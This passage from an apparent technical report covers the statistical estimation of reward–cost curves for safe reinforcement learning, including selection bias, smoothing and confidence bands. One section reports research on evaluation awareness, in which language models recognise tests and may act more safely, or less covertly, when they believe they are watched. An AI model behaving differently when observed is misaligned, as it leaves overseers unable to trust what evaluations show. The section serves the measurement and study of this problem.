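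Unlike total variation, this measure accounts for how much costs vary. For normally distributed costs with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it equals $(y-m)^2/2\sigma^2$. For example, suppose two hypothetical policies both have an average cost of 19, with standard deviations of 10 and 20. At a threshold of $y = 25$, their stabilities are 0.18 and 0.045, so the steadier policy withstands a shift four times as large. The total variation bound gives both policies the same tolerance.

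Policies that perform equally well in testing can perform quite differently later. Namkoong and colleagues trained two standard classifiers on data from 2015 to predict who was using healthcare. The classifiers were almost equally accurate on other data from 2015, but their accuracy diverged sharply in the following years. In this problem and a queueing problem, the designs with the highest stability kept performing well under a range of shifts.

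Stability has two drawbacks for a safety budget. It is infinite for any shift to situations absent from the test, so it does not account for the new kinds of episode that a team may fear most. It is also hard to estimate when the threshold is far above the mean, because the estimate then depends on rare, costly episodes. For costs with a long tail like that of a gamma distribution, Namkoong and colleagues prove that no estimator can avoid this difficulty. Halving the error takes about four times as much data when the threshold is below twice the mean cost, and about 16 times as much when it is four times the mean cost.

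Which system is most stable depends on the type of shift. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (2024) compared ordinary training with two methods designed for robustness: adversarial training and a method that gives more weight to large errors. Both made the model more stable, but adversarial training was better against corrupted data, while the other method was better against changes in the mix of sub-populations.

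### Small changes at every step

A change in the environment's response can be too small to notice in one step and still matter over an episode. Suppose the distribution of the next state differs from the one in the test by at most $\varepsilon$ in total variation. Then the real episode departs from the test episode with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, and after that anything may happen. Over $T$ steps, the probability of a departure is at most

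$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^T\;\le\;T\varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1%, the probability of at least one departure in 100 steps is 9.5%, which exceeds the tolerance of both B and C. Departures would have to be rarer than about one in 3,600 steps to stay within C's tolerance of 2.7%.

The bound of 9.5 units is a little pessimistic, because a departure can't affect earlier costs. The robot's cost is at most 1 per step, so a departure halfway through can add no more than 50. Adding up the possible damage at each step gives a rise of at most 4.8 units, which B's margin covers but C's does not. However, this limit grows with roughly the square of the episode length, and would be 18.7 at 200 steps.

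Total variation also works poorly for physical movement. A real robot almost never lands in exactly the simulated position, so $\varepsilon$ could be close to 1 even for an excellent simulator. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the simulated states lie from the real ones. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, their bound is

$$J_C^{\text{real}}(\pi)\;\le\;J_C^{\text{sim}}(\pi)+\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\bar D.$$

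$\bar D$ is the average distance per step and $L$ is the fastest rate at which the expected future cost can change as the state changes. At a discount factor of 0.99, the fraction multiplies $L$ by 99. For example, if the average error were one centimetre and $L$ were 2 units of cost per metre, the error term would add about 2 units. Neither $\bar D$ nor $L$ is known before the robot has run in the real world, so As and colleagues use a penalty in place of the error term. They vary the simulator's physical settings, measure how much the predicted next states disagree, and add a multiple of that disagreement to the cost during training. Their safety guarantee holds only if this penalty is at least as large as the true error term.

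### Policies moved to altered environments

In experiments, cost can rise by far more than the few units in the robot example. Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025), in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained simulated robots to move around while avoiding hazards. They then tested each policy at 64 combinations of mass and friction, from 0.5 to 1.5 times the original values. They had trained some policies with random noise added to the actions, hoping this would help the policies cope with unfamiliar physics.

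| Task and cost limit | No noise, average cost | No noise, worst cost | Noise of 0.29, average cost | Noise of 0.29, worst cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hazard, limit 5 | 316.7 | 805.1 | 0.1 | 3.2 |
| Five hazards, limit 8 | 268.6 | 862.6 | 18.1 | 95.7 |
| Eight hazards and eight movable obstacles, limit 25 | 89.3 | 536.9 | 168.2 | 859.0 |

On the first task, noise determined whether a policy was safe at all 64 settings or very unsafe on average. On the third task, the policies ranked in the opposite order. Zubia and colleagues trained only one batch of policies, so they warn against drawing conclusions about the best amount of noise, though they consider the costs of these particular policies accurate. The table still shows that policies can respond very differently to a shift.

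To test the SPiDR penalty, As and colleagues moved policies from simulation to two real robots, a remote-controlled racing car and a four-legged walker. They compared it mainly with *domain randomisation*, the common practice of training across many simulated versions of the physics. The policies trained with domain randomisation met the cost limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on both robots. One reason is that the limit applied to the average over all simulated versions, while a real robot has only one set of physical properties, which may be worse than average. The policies trained with the SPiDR penalty met the limit on both robots.

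On the car, the cautious SPiDR policy also earned more reward than the randomised one, because the randomised policy was faster and kept overshooting its target. On the walker, both policies lost a similar amount of reward. The car had only five real trials and the walker ten, which is enough to detect a large violation but not to show that a policy reliably stays under its limit.

The method that performs best in one environment may not be best in another, even after retraining there. Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, trained two of their own algorithms in simple mazes and counted the training episodes that reached the goal within a cost budget of 5. In a one-room maze, the interquartile mean over ten seeds was about 8,160 such episodes for SafeDQN and about 3,790 for SafeDSR. In a two-room maze, it was 98 for SafeDQN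 and about 2,140 for SafeDSR. SafeDQN did much better in two rooms with more training, so the comparison also depends on the amount of training.

A team can test a policy under conditions that differ from those in training. In the navigation tasks that Kwon and colleagues used, the goals and hazards were near the centre during training and near the edge during testing. The version of their policy that avoids actions with a high predicted cost had a lower mean cost than the baseline in all five environments, but a lower final return in four of them. Such a test is more informative than one on familiar layouts, though it covers only the change that the team thought of.

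### A new definition of harm

Rescoring the old episodes with a new definition of harm measures how much harm the old policies cause, but the best policy under that definition may be one that nobody trained.

SafeDSR, a method from Girstl and colleagues, separately learns where the agent will go and the safety cost of being there. If the cost changes, the method can relearn only the cost and keep what it learned about where the agent will go. The researchers trained the agent in a maze with a diamond-shaped costly area, then changed that area to a larger square. In a harsher test, they swapped the free and costly areas almost completely. The agent found workable paths in both cases.

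They show these paths instead of comparing costs before and after the layout changes, because a new layout can make the task easier or harder by any amount. Similarly, if the definition of harm changes, a budget of 25 on the old reward–cost curve has no particular meaning under the new definition, so the team would need to redraw the curve and reconsider the budget.

The data also include few records of what happens in areas the policy avoided, and a new rule may send it into those areas. Girstl and colleagues reduced this problem by first giving the network random positions from the whole maze. Without that step, retraining the full model sometimes made performance worse.

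### AI models that recognise tests

A language model may also behave differently in tests than in deployment because it detects that it is being tested. Researchers call this detection *evaluation awareness*.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. The models were shown transcripts from a collection of 413 tests and 333 real uses, and asked whether each was a test. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real use, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. The measurement has biases. For example, about 11% of the variation in the ratings of real conversations came from which model had written them.

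Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs. They also cite Anthropic's report that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. These rates are lower limits, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six open-weight models it examined distinguish internally between tests and real use.

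The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that Schoen and colleagues (2025), in joint work by Apollo Research and OpenAI, found that adding or removing reasoning about tests changed how often models took covert actions. But Knecht and colleagues (2026) found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models, and Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) found effects that differed in direction between models. So a team can't assume that its model behaves better in tests, or use a standard figure to correct for any difference. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

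Resampling a test can't correct the error that arises when a model behaves differently in tests than in deployment. Suppose an assistant recognises 80% of test prompts as tests, and gives harmful answers to 0.5% of those and 5% of the rest. A test with 2,000 prompts will find a harm rate of around 1.4% ± 0.5 percentage points. If the assistant never mistakes real use for a test, its harm rate in deployment is 5%. Bootstrap estimates will also centre on 1.4%, because each bootstrap sample contains about the same mixture of recognised and unrecognised prompts, and so will estimates from rerunning the test with new random seeds.

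Reweighting would work if the team knew which prompts the assistant had recognised as tests, and if the remaining prompts were representative. The team could then use only the 400 unrecognised prompts, which give an estimate of 5% ± 2.1 percentage points. But if the team relied on the assistant mentioning the test, and the assistant did so in only half of the cases where it recognised one, the team would discard 800 prompts and keep 1,200. The assistant would have recognised 800 of those 1,200, and the estimate would be 2%. If the assistant recognised every prompt, the test would provide no information about how it behaves with real users.

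Evaluators with access to a model's internals can also try to adjust its activations so that it behaves during a test as it does with real users. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes work by Hua and colleagues (2025), who succeeded in doing this with a model they had trained to act differently when it recognised a test. It is less clear how well the method works on a model that developed test awareness without being deliberately trained to, because evaluators then don't know what the correct behaviour would look like.

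Test recognition can also distort comparisons between models. If a newer model recognises more tests than an older one and is more careful when it does, its point on the estimated curve shifts further towards low harm. The newer model may then appear to offer a better tradeoff between reward and harm, even if both models cause the same harm in deployment.

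## How selection and smoothing distort the estimated curve and its slope

Even when every measured point is an unbiased estimate, the curve drawn through them can be biased. Teams usually drop every *dominated* policy, meaning one that another policy beats on both reward and cost. They may then smooth the remaining points, join them with lines and read off a slope. Dropping dominated points makes the curve look too good, incomplete training makes it look too bad, and smoothing can do either.

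### Why undominated points tend to be lucky

Suppose all five invented robot policies truly had a cost of 25 and a reward of 19, with the same standard errors as before, 2 for cost and 0.5 for reward. There would be no true tradeoff, but the estimates would still scatter, and a policy with a low estimated cost or a high estimated reward would be hard to dominate. If the errors are independent, an average of 2.3 of the five policies will be undominated, with estimated costs about 0.9 too low and estimated rewards about 0.2 too high. An undominated point with a higher cost than another must also have a higher reward, so whenever two or more points remain, they form a rising curve, and the team would see a tradeoff that doesn't exist.

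The lowest of the five estimated costs is even further off. It averages about 22.7, so a team with a budget of 25 would usually think it had found a policy that stayed under budget with some margin.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, describe this problem for anyone who picks the option with the best estimated value. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Adapted to costs, let $\hat C_i$ be an unbiased estimate of the true cost $C_i$, let $i^*$ be the policy with the lowest estimate, and let $j$ be the policy with the lowest true cost. Then

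$$\hat C_{i^*}-C_{i^*}\;\le\;\hat C_{i^*}-C_j\;\le\;\hat C_j-C_j.$$

The first step holds because no true cost is lower than $C_j$, and the second because no estimate is lower than $\hat C_{i^*}$. The right-hand side has mean zero, so the estimate for the chosen policy is too low on average, or at best unbiased. The errors don't have to be normally distributed or independent.

The bias depends on how many policies there are and how much their true values differ. With equal true values and independent normal errors, it is 0.56 standard errors for two policies, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. It shrinks as the true values move further apart. For three policies, it falls from 0.85 standard errors when the true values are equal to 0.54, 0.21 and 0.07 when neighbours differ by one, two and three standard errors. These figures come from a correction that Smith and Winkler (2007) published after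 finding an error in their simulation. The original article gave 0.22 for a gap of one standard error, less than half the corrected value.

In the original robot example, the costs of neighbouring policies differ by 2.5 standard errors, so this bias would be small. It is more of a concern when a team trains hundreds of policies with slightly different settings. Testing all the policies on the same episodes reduces the bias, because luck that affects every policy equally can't make one look better than another. With a correlation of 0.8 between the cost estimates, the lowest of the five estimates would average 24.0 instead of 22.7.

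Most teams would choose the policy with the highest reward among those whose estimated cost is within the budget, rather than the policy with the lowest cost. This rule also favours policies whose estimates are too favourable by chance. When a policy with a true cost of 27 gets an estimate within the budget of 25, that estimate averages 24.0, the same cost the team measured for D.

The review *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) explains that a confidence interval with 95% coverage for a policy named in advance has lower coverage for whichever policy is selected as the best. If the five policies have the same true cost, the usual interval for the one with the lowest estimated cost contains the true cost 88% of the time, and almost all the misses are underestimates. A one-sided upper limit, which a team would compare with its budget, has only 77% coverage.

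A similar problem occurs in finance, where an efficient frontier shows the best expected return at each level of risk. Basak, Jagannathan and Ma note that when investors build an efficient portfolio from estimated inputs, the variance they estimate from the same data is significantly lower than the portfolio's true variance.

Selection can also remove policies that belong on the curve. *Performance Metrics for Multi-Objective Optimisation Algorithms Under Noise* (2023) distinguishes "error by inclusion", which leaves a dominated option on the frontier, from "error by exclusion", which removes an undominated one. It adds that people may choose the wrong option even from the right set because they see only the noisy values.

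### Fresh test data and its price

The simplest remedy is to choose a policy using one set of episodes and estimate its cost using another. The luck that favored the policy during selection doesn't carry over to the new episodes, so the second estimate is unbiased. For the robot, running the chosen policy for 100 new episodes adds 20% to the original 500, which seems a small increase for removing the bias from the most important estimate. Retesting all five policies would double the total.

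*Handling Noise in Search-Based Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) computes the quality of a whole frontier twice, first from the noisy values found during the search and then after averaging 30 repetitions of each solution. The difference shows how much of the apparent quality came from luck. Some points may turn out to be dominated after retesting, and a team that drops them and reports the rest is selecting again. The same happens if a policy fails its fresh test and the team tries others until one passes, which calls for a correction for multiple tests.

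If the team cannot run more episodes, it can split the existing ones. Using 50 episodes to choose and 50 to estimate raises the standard error of each cost from 2 to 2.8. The choice also gets worse because it uses less data. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023), in *Inference on Winners*, measured this loss in simulations based on JOBSTART, a trial of job training at 13 sites in the United States. Splitting the data in half reduced the average benefit at the selected site by more than 25%.

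Selection does not always explain a disappointing result. In JOBSTART, one site raised earnings by more than $6,500 over two years, but a later attempt to copy its programme at 12 other sites changed earnings by an estimated −$1,135, with a standard error of $1,315. In the simulations, the usual estimate for the winning site was too high about 85% of the time, and 95% intervals contained the truth only about 80% of the time. Yet when Andrews and colleagues corrected the actual JOBSTART estimate for selection, it hardly changed. The winning site was so far ahead of the others that luck alone could not explain the failure to replicate.

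The corrections by Andrews and colleagues need no new data. A *conditional* interval contains the true values that are plausible for the winning option, given that it won. According to *Valuing Winners* (2026), such intervals can become infinitely long when the best options are close together. Andrews and colleagues therefore recommend a *hybrid* method, which limits the conditional interval using a wider interval that is valid for all the options at once.

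They compared the methods on neighbourhoods selected for the later incomes of children who grew up there. The estimates are average gains in income rank across 50 areas, measured in percentile points.

| Method | Average estimated gain | Average width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Usual, ignoring selection | 12.25 | 1.13 |
| Hybrid | 10.27 | 3.58 |
| Conditional | 8.19 | 21.46 |

The gain is still clear after the hybrid correction, but the interval is about three times as wide. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, instead add some randomness to the selection. They report that this gives shorter intervals than existing methods and choices almost as good as taking the top scores. They list the top models on leaderboards among the applications.

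None of these corrections was designed for choosing the highest reward under a cost limit, where errors in measuring both reward and cost affect the choice. A fresh test would not need to be adapted to this problem, so it would be the better option whenever the team has the resources to run one.

### Policies that fall short of the true curve

Imperfect training has the opposite effect and lowers the estimated curve. No policy can lie above the true curve, and most trained policies lie below it because the algorithm stopped early, explored too little or had poor settings. On the block-pushing task in *CRAX*, Tomilin and colleagues changed one setting that limits how far each update can move the policy. The rewards of three safe training methods rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81, and all three overtook a method that had previously been ahead. A curve based on the old setting would have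 underestimated the reward available on that task by more than half.

The curve also depends on the algorithm. Spoor and colleagues drew curves for two standard algorithms, PPO and SAC, on the task where a robot circles inside a boundary. The curves had different shapes, and PPO offered the better tradeoff, although the SAC curve used only five seeds and 15 penalties.

Averaging over training runs lowers the curve further, even if every run is as good as possible for its cost. Suppose half the runs of a training method produce policies like A, with a cost of 9 and a reward of 10, and the other half produce policies like E, with a cost of 29 and a reward of 20. Their average cost is 19 and their average reward is 15, but C earns 17 at the same cost. Plotting the best run instead of the average avoids this problem, but the best run is likely to be a lucky one.

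The two biases can't be relied on to cancel. More test episodes reduce the selection bias but not the training shortfall. The biases also matter for different decisions. Whether better training could have produced a better policy is irrelevant to a team that only wants to know if D is safe enough to deploy, but it matters a lot to a regulator who wants to know how much reward a stricter budget would sacrifice. For example, if poor training lowered policy B's reward by 3 units, the measured slope between B and C would be 1.2 instead of 0.6, doubling the apparent loss of reward from a stricter budget.

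### The Leiden study of estimated frontiers

Spoor and colleagues, at Leiden University, ran an unusually direct check of how well an estimated curve predicts new training runs. They estimated curves for eight tasks, four involving navigation and four with a speed limit, using 25 fixed penalties (Lagrange multipliers between about 0.1 and 10). They averaged each run's reward and cost over the last 5% of its 35 million training steps, then smoothed the results and drew 95% confidence bands for the mean curve.

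For two cost limits on each task, the study read off the multiplier at which the cost curve crosses the limit and used it for ten new training runs. It also included ten runs at each limit with each of two methods that adjust the multiplier automatically. The whole study took 2,480 training runs.

The table shows the mean costs of the new runs with fixed multipliers. Each interval extends 2.26 times the standard deviation divided by √10 on either side of the mean, assuming that the published standard deviations measure the spread between the ten runs.

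| Task | Lower limit | Mean cost (95% interval) | Higher limit | Mean cost (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 10 | 3.9 (2.1 to 5.8) | 25 | 4.8 (1.9 to 7.6) |
| Goal | 10 | 8.5 (5.0 to 12.0) | 25 | 25.5 (24.2 to 26.8) |
| Button | 10 | 11.4 (9.9 to 12.9) | 25 | 14.1 (10.6 to 17.6) |
| Push | 10 | 11.9 (10.1 to 13.6) | 25 | 28.1 (23.9 to 32.2) |
| Hopper | 25 | 6.3 (1.8 to 10.8) | 400 | 429 (287 to 571) |
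| Walker | 25 | 3.0 (0.2 to 5.7) | 400 | 410 (182 to 638) |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 4.8 (2.7 to 6.9) | 400 | 284 (0 to 590) |
| Ant | 25 | 0.5 (0 to 1.2) | 400 | 506 (295 to 718) |

The mean cost exceeded the limit in 7 of the 16 settings. A team that aims exactly at a limit should expect to exceed it about half the time, so this doesn't show that the curves were biased. Spoor and colleagues raise the possibility of training with a stricter limit for this reason. Only Push at a limit of 10 exceeded the limit by more than the error in the new runs. Even that case is doubtful, because the curve also came from ten runs per multiplier. Allowing for a similar error in the curve would widen the interval by about a third, enough to include 10. The excess for Goal at a limit of 25 is well within the error.

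The misses below the limit are harder to explain by chance. In seven settings, the whole interval lies below it, often far below. On Circle, the curve predicted that raising the multiplier from 0.8 to 1.07 would reduce the cost from 25 to 10, but the new runs had costs of 4.75 and 3.91.

Spoor and colleagues attribute small deviations from the curve to smoothing, as well as the results on one task where the new runs landed far from the limit of 25. Smoothing can cause such an error by overestimating the cost. For example, if three neighbouring multipliers had true costs of 60, 10 and 5, a moving average would give 25 for the middle one. A team with a limit of 25 would choose that multiplier and get a policy with a cost of 10. The average is too high wherever the cost falls steeply and then levels off as the multiplier rises, because it includes the high costs on the steep side.

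The policy from the new runs can still be good. On Circle, the new runs reached a reward of 45.2 at a cost of 4.75, while one of the automatic methods reached 46.1 at a cost of 23.4. The slope between these two points is only about 0.05, whereas the smoothed curve rises steeply up to a cost of about 20. The true bend may therefore be at a much lower cost than the published curve suggests. A reader who trusted the steep part could think that a cost limit of 10 would sacrifice a lot of reward, when it might sacrifice very little.

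### When smoothing helps and when it hurts

Smoothing reduces noise but adds some bias. As an example, we can treat the rewards in the robot table as true values and have the team estimate the reward at C by averaging it with the rewards at neighbouring points.

| Estimate of the reward at C (invented, true value 17) | Average estimate | Standard error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| C alone | 17.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
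| Average of B, C and D | 16.7 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Average of all five | 16.0 | 0.22 | 1.02 |

Averaging three points reduces the total error slightly, but averaging five doubles it, even though the five-point average has the smallest standard error. The usual 95% interval around the five-point average would be 16.0 ± 0.4, which excludes the true reward. A narrow band around a smoothed curve can therefore be a sign of heavy smoothing. At a minimum, a published curve should include the unsmoothed points and the width of the smoothing window.

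Joining neighbouring points with straight lines is safer in some ways. If the operator can mix policies, every point on the line between C and D is achievable, so the line can't overstate the true curve except through errors in C and D. Concavity also limits how far the true curve can rise above the line. At a cost of 21.5, halfway between C and D, the line gives a reward of 18. Extending the line from B through C gives 18.5 at that cost, and a concave curve through these points can't be higher. If the four measured points from B to E lay exactly on the true curve, the interpolation error would be at most 0.5.

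Some teams also drop points that make the curve non-concave, which is another way of selecting points whose estimates are high by chance. If the reward for C is 0.5 too high by chance, the slope from B to C rises from 0.6 to 0.7 and the slope from C to D falls from 0.4 to 0.3. The curve then appears to bend more than it does, and C is more likely to be kept.

### The price of safety as a ratio of two uncertain differences

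The estimated shadow price between C and D is the difference in reward divided by the difference in cost. If the team tested the policies on separate episodes, the standard errors of these differences are 0.71 and 2.83. Assuming that errors in reward and cost are independent, the usual approximation gives

$$\hat s=\frac{19-17}{24-19}=0.4,\qquad \mathrm{SE}(\hat s)\approx\frac15\sqrt{0.71^2+0.4^2\times 2.83^2}\approx 0.27.$$

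This suggests a 95% interval from −0.1 to 0.9, but the approximation is poor because the denominator is so uncertain. The difference in cost is 5 ± 5.5, so the true difference might be close to zero, which would make the ratio very high.

Fieller's method deals with this by testing each possible price $s$ separately. If $s$ is the true price, the difference in reward minus $s$ times the difference in cost should be zero apart from sampling error. The 95% confidence set contains every $s$ that satisfies

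$$\big|\,2-5s\,\big|\;\le\;1.96\sqrt{0.71^2+s^2\times 2.83^2}.$$

Solving this gives all slopes above 0.10 and all slopes below −3.6, but the negative ones can be ignored because the true curve never falls. So the data show that extra permitted harm between C and D brings some reward, but they put no upper limit on the slope. The usual interval suggests almost the opposite, because it includes a slope of zero but excludes a slope of 1.

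*A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) describes the three possible results of Fieller's method: an ordinary interval, an unbounded set that excludes some values, and a set that excludes none. *Ratios* (2007), a guide to such intervals, explains that the set is bounded only if the denominator differs significantly from zero. The guide also cites proofs that any method which always gives finite limits can fall arbitrarily far short of its stated coverage, so an unbounded set need not mean that Fieller's method has failed.

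Testing the policies on the same episodes makes the estimated slope much more precise. If the results for C and D have a correlation of 0.8 in both reward and cost, the standard error of the slope between them falls from 0.27 to 0.12, and Fieller's confidence set becomes a bounded interval.

| Step (invented) | Estimated price | 95% set, separate episodes | 95% set, common episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
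| A to B | 0.8 | 0.34 and above | 0.52 to 1.61 |
| B to C | 0.6 | 0.23 and above | 0.38 to 1.22 |
| C to D | 0.4 | 0.10 and above | 0.23 to 0.83 |
| D to E | 0.2 | any price | 0.07 to 0.46 |

With separate episodes, the step from D to E, where the budget lies, gives no information about the slope. If the team has no common episodes, it can compare policies that are further apart. Going from C straight to E gives a slope of 0.3, with a 95% interval from 0.14 to 0.73, and requires no extra testing. But 0.3 is an average over the range from 19 to 29, so it hides any change in slope within that range. For a team deciding whether to move its budget by a few units, that average is probably more useful than a local slope it can't measure.

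### Kinks in the curve

When straight lines join a few policies to form the curve, its slope jumps at each policy. Suppose D's true cost is exactly 25, the same as the budget, and the other invented values are correct. Tightening the budget then loses 0.33 units of reward per unit of cost, because the team has to mix D with C. Loosening it gains 0.25 units of reward per unit of cost, because the team mixes D with E. Every value from 0.25 to 0.33 is a valid Lagrange multiplier at that point.

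A single estimate of the slope will be about 0.33 if D's measured cost is above 25 and about 0.25 if it is below, and each happens half the time. Running more episodes makes the two values more precise but doesn't make the estimate converge to one of them. The gap is small here but could be much larger on a curve with a sharp bend. The team should therefore report the loss from tightening and the gain from loosening as separate numbers.

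The ordinary bootstrap doesn't solve the problem, because it treats the original estimate as the truth and so puts the kink in the wrong place relative to the data. To see how uncertain the price is, the team might resample its episodes and count how often D's cost is above the budget. This happens in about 31% of resamples if the original estimate was 24, and in about 84% if it was 27. When D's true cost is 25, this share is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100%, regardless of the number of episodes.

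The height of the curve at the budget doesn't jump at a kink, but the kink still causes problems for the bootstrap. Fang and Santos (2014) prove in *Inference on Directionally Differentiable Functions* that when the underlying estimates are approximately normal in large samples, the bootstrap is valid for a function of them only if the function is fully differentiable at the true values, with no kink there. They also propose another resampling method that remains valid when there is a kink.

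### Multipliers logged during training

Many safe training methods adjust the Lagrange multiplier as they go, so it is tempting to read the shadow price from the training log. The two are equal at the optimum, but during training the multiplier is part of a feedback loop that raises the penalty when the policy is over its limit and lowers it otherwise. A common rule is

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\;\lambda_k+\eta\,(\hat J_C-d)\big),$$

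where $\eta$ is a step size. The current multiplier therefore reflects its starting value and every past violation, including those caused by noise. With the step size of 0.035 that Spoor and colleagues list, a cost estimate that is 2 units too high raises the multiplier by 0.07. That is about a third of the invented price between D and E, and it remains until later updates reverse it.

Solving for the best multiplier at each stage would be no better. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that for a fixed policy, the exact solution is zero when the cost is below the budget and the maximum allowed value when it is above. If D's true cost were 24, a noisy estimate from 100 episodes would put the multiplier at zero in 69% of tests and at its maximum in the other 31%, but never at the curve's actual slope. Yu and colleagues add that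 the gradual updates used in practice can oscillate, because the policy changes in response to the multiplier. They propose a smoother rule that keeps costs closer to the limit, but a stable multiplier doesn't necessarily estimate the slope accurately.

The multipliers may also be in the wrong units. Spoor and colleagues rescale the cost gradient during training to the same length as the reward gradient. If $\beta$ is the scaling factor, a multiplier of $\lambda$ gives an effective penalty of $\lambda\beta$ per unit of cost, and $\beta$ changes throughout training. With exact gradients, $\beta$ would equal the local shadow price at any smooth point on the true curve, so a multiplier of 0.8 would mean a penalty of 80% of that price. Policies would tend to drift towards higher costs with a multiplier below 1 and towards lower costs with one above 1, which may be another reason why the retrained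 policies ended up so far from their limits. The multipliers in the study are therefore useful as settings for the same training code, but they don't measure how many units of reward a unit of harm is worth.

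## Confidence bands for the whole curve

A pointwise 95% interval contains the true curve in 95% of repeated tests at a single budget chosen before looking at the data. A simultaneous 95% band contains the curve at every budget at once in 95% of repeated tests. It is wider because a miss at any budget counts as a failure.

An operator whose regulator sets the budget needs only the pointwise interval at that budget. But people often draw a curve because they haven't chosen a budget yet. They look for the place where it flattens, or for the lowest budget that seems to guarantee some target reward. Their choice then depends partly on the errors in the curve, because they are more likely to pick a budget where the curve looks good by chance. A simultaneous band stays valid however they choose, because when it contains the true curve, it does so at every budget.

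The robot table contains ten 95% intervals, five for cost and five for reward. If the errors are independent, all ten intervals contain their true values in only about 60% ($0.95^{10}$) of repeated tests.

### A band for the five robot policies

The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error probability among the intervals. If each of the ten intervals has a 0.5% chance of missing its true value, the chance that at least one misses is at most 5%, however the errors are correlated. This raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.81, so the margins become 5.6 for cost and 1.4 for reward. Each policy's two intervals form a box on the graph, and with a probability of at least 95%, all five boxes contain their policies' true values.

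| Policy (invented) | Lowest plausible cost | Highest plausible cost | Lowest plausible reward | Highest plausible reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.4 | 14.6 | 8.6 | 11.4 |
| B | 8.4 | 19.6 | 12.6 | 15.4 |
| C | 13.4 | 24.6 | 15.6 | 18.4 |
| D | 18.4 | 29.6 | 17.6 | 20.4 |
| E | 23.4 | 34.6 | 18.6 | 21.4 |

To turn the boxes into a band, take any budget $d$ and suppose that all the boxes are right. If a policy's highest plausible cost is at most $d$, that policy really does meet the budget, so the best reward at $d$ is at least its lowest plausible reward. If a policy really meets the budget, its lowest plausible cost must be at most $d$, and its reward can't exceed its highest plausible reward. Writing $c_i^-$ and $c_i^+$ for the cost limits of policy $i$, and $r_i^-$ and $r_i^+$ for its reward limits, the band runs from $L(d)$ to $U(d)$:

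$$L(d)=\max_{i:\,c_i^+\le d} r_i^-,\qquad U(d)=\max_{i:\,c_i^-\le d} r_i^+.$$

At a budget of 25, policies A, B and C are within the budget even at their highest plausible costs, though C only barely is. The lower limit of the band is the largest of their lowest plausible rewards, which is C's 15.6. All five policies are within the budget at their lowest plausible costs, so the upper limit is the largest of all five highest plausible rewards, which is E's 21.4. Repeating this for other budgets gives the lower and upper edges of the band, which are both step functions.

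| Budget (invented example) | Best estimated reward, no mixing | Band from uncorrected 95% intervals | Simultaneous 95% band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | no lower limit, up to 11.0 | no lower limit, up to 15.4 |
| 15 | 14 | 9.0 to 15.0 | 8.6 to 18.4 |
| 20 | 17 | 13.0 to 18.0 | 12.6 to 20.4 |
| 25 | 19 | 16.0 to 20.0 | 15.6 to 21.4 |
| 30 | 20 | 18.0 to 21.0 | 17.6 to 21.4 |
| 35 | 20 | 19.0 to 21.0 | 18.6 to 21.4 |

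The correction matters most for the upper limit, because it makes some excluded policies eligible again. The uncorrected interval for E's cost starts at 25.1, which rules E out at a budget of 25. The wider, corrected box includes costs within that budget, so E is no longer ruled out.

The multiplier doesn't depend on how many budgets someone looks at, because only ten numbers are uncertain. If the boxes contain the true values of those numbers, the staircases must also be correct at every budget.

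Most of the band's width at a budget of 25 comes from uncertainty about which policies meet the budget. If the team knew all five costs exactly and had to estimate only the rewards, the band would run from 17.7 to 20.3. Testing each policy on 400 episodes instead of 100 would halve the width and height of every box and give a band from 16.3 to 19.7, but it still wouldn't guarantee that D is within budget. D would count toward the lower limit only after about 3,150 episodes per policy. If the team used the normal approximation and made a claim only about D, about 1,100 episodes of D would be enough.

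The team can do better if the operator is willing to mix policies. Straight lines between the corners of the staircase are then also valid, for the same reason that mixing makes the true curve concave. At a budget of 22, mixing B with C raises the lower limit from 12.6 to 14.0, and mixing D with E raises the upper limit from 20.4 to 21.1.

If the team cares only about the reward it can count on, it can use one-sided limits instead of intervals. Ten one-sided limits need a multiplier of 2.58, which lowers C's highest plausible cost to 24.2. C then qualifies at a budget of 24.5, which raises the lower limit on reward there from 12.6 to 15.7. Because small changes like this can shift a staircase band sharply near the edge of a box, it would be unwise to read much into exactly where a step falls.

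When the curve describes a training method instead of five fixed policies, the sample size is the number of training runs, and the correction makes the intervals much wider. With ten runs per setting, a single 95% interval extends 2.26 standard errors to each side. A joint band for 25 settings, the number of penalties Spoor and colleagues used for each curve, involves 50 intervals, and each must extend 4.78 standard errors to each side. A reader who sees a narrow shaded region around a curve from ten seeds should check whether it shows single intervals or a joint band.

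### Using the correlation between errors

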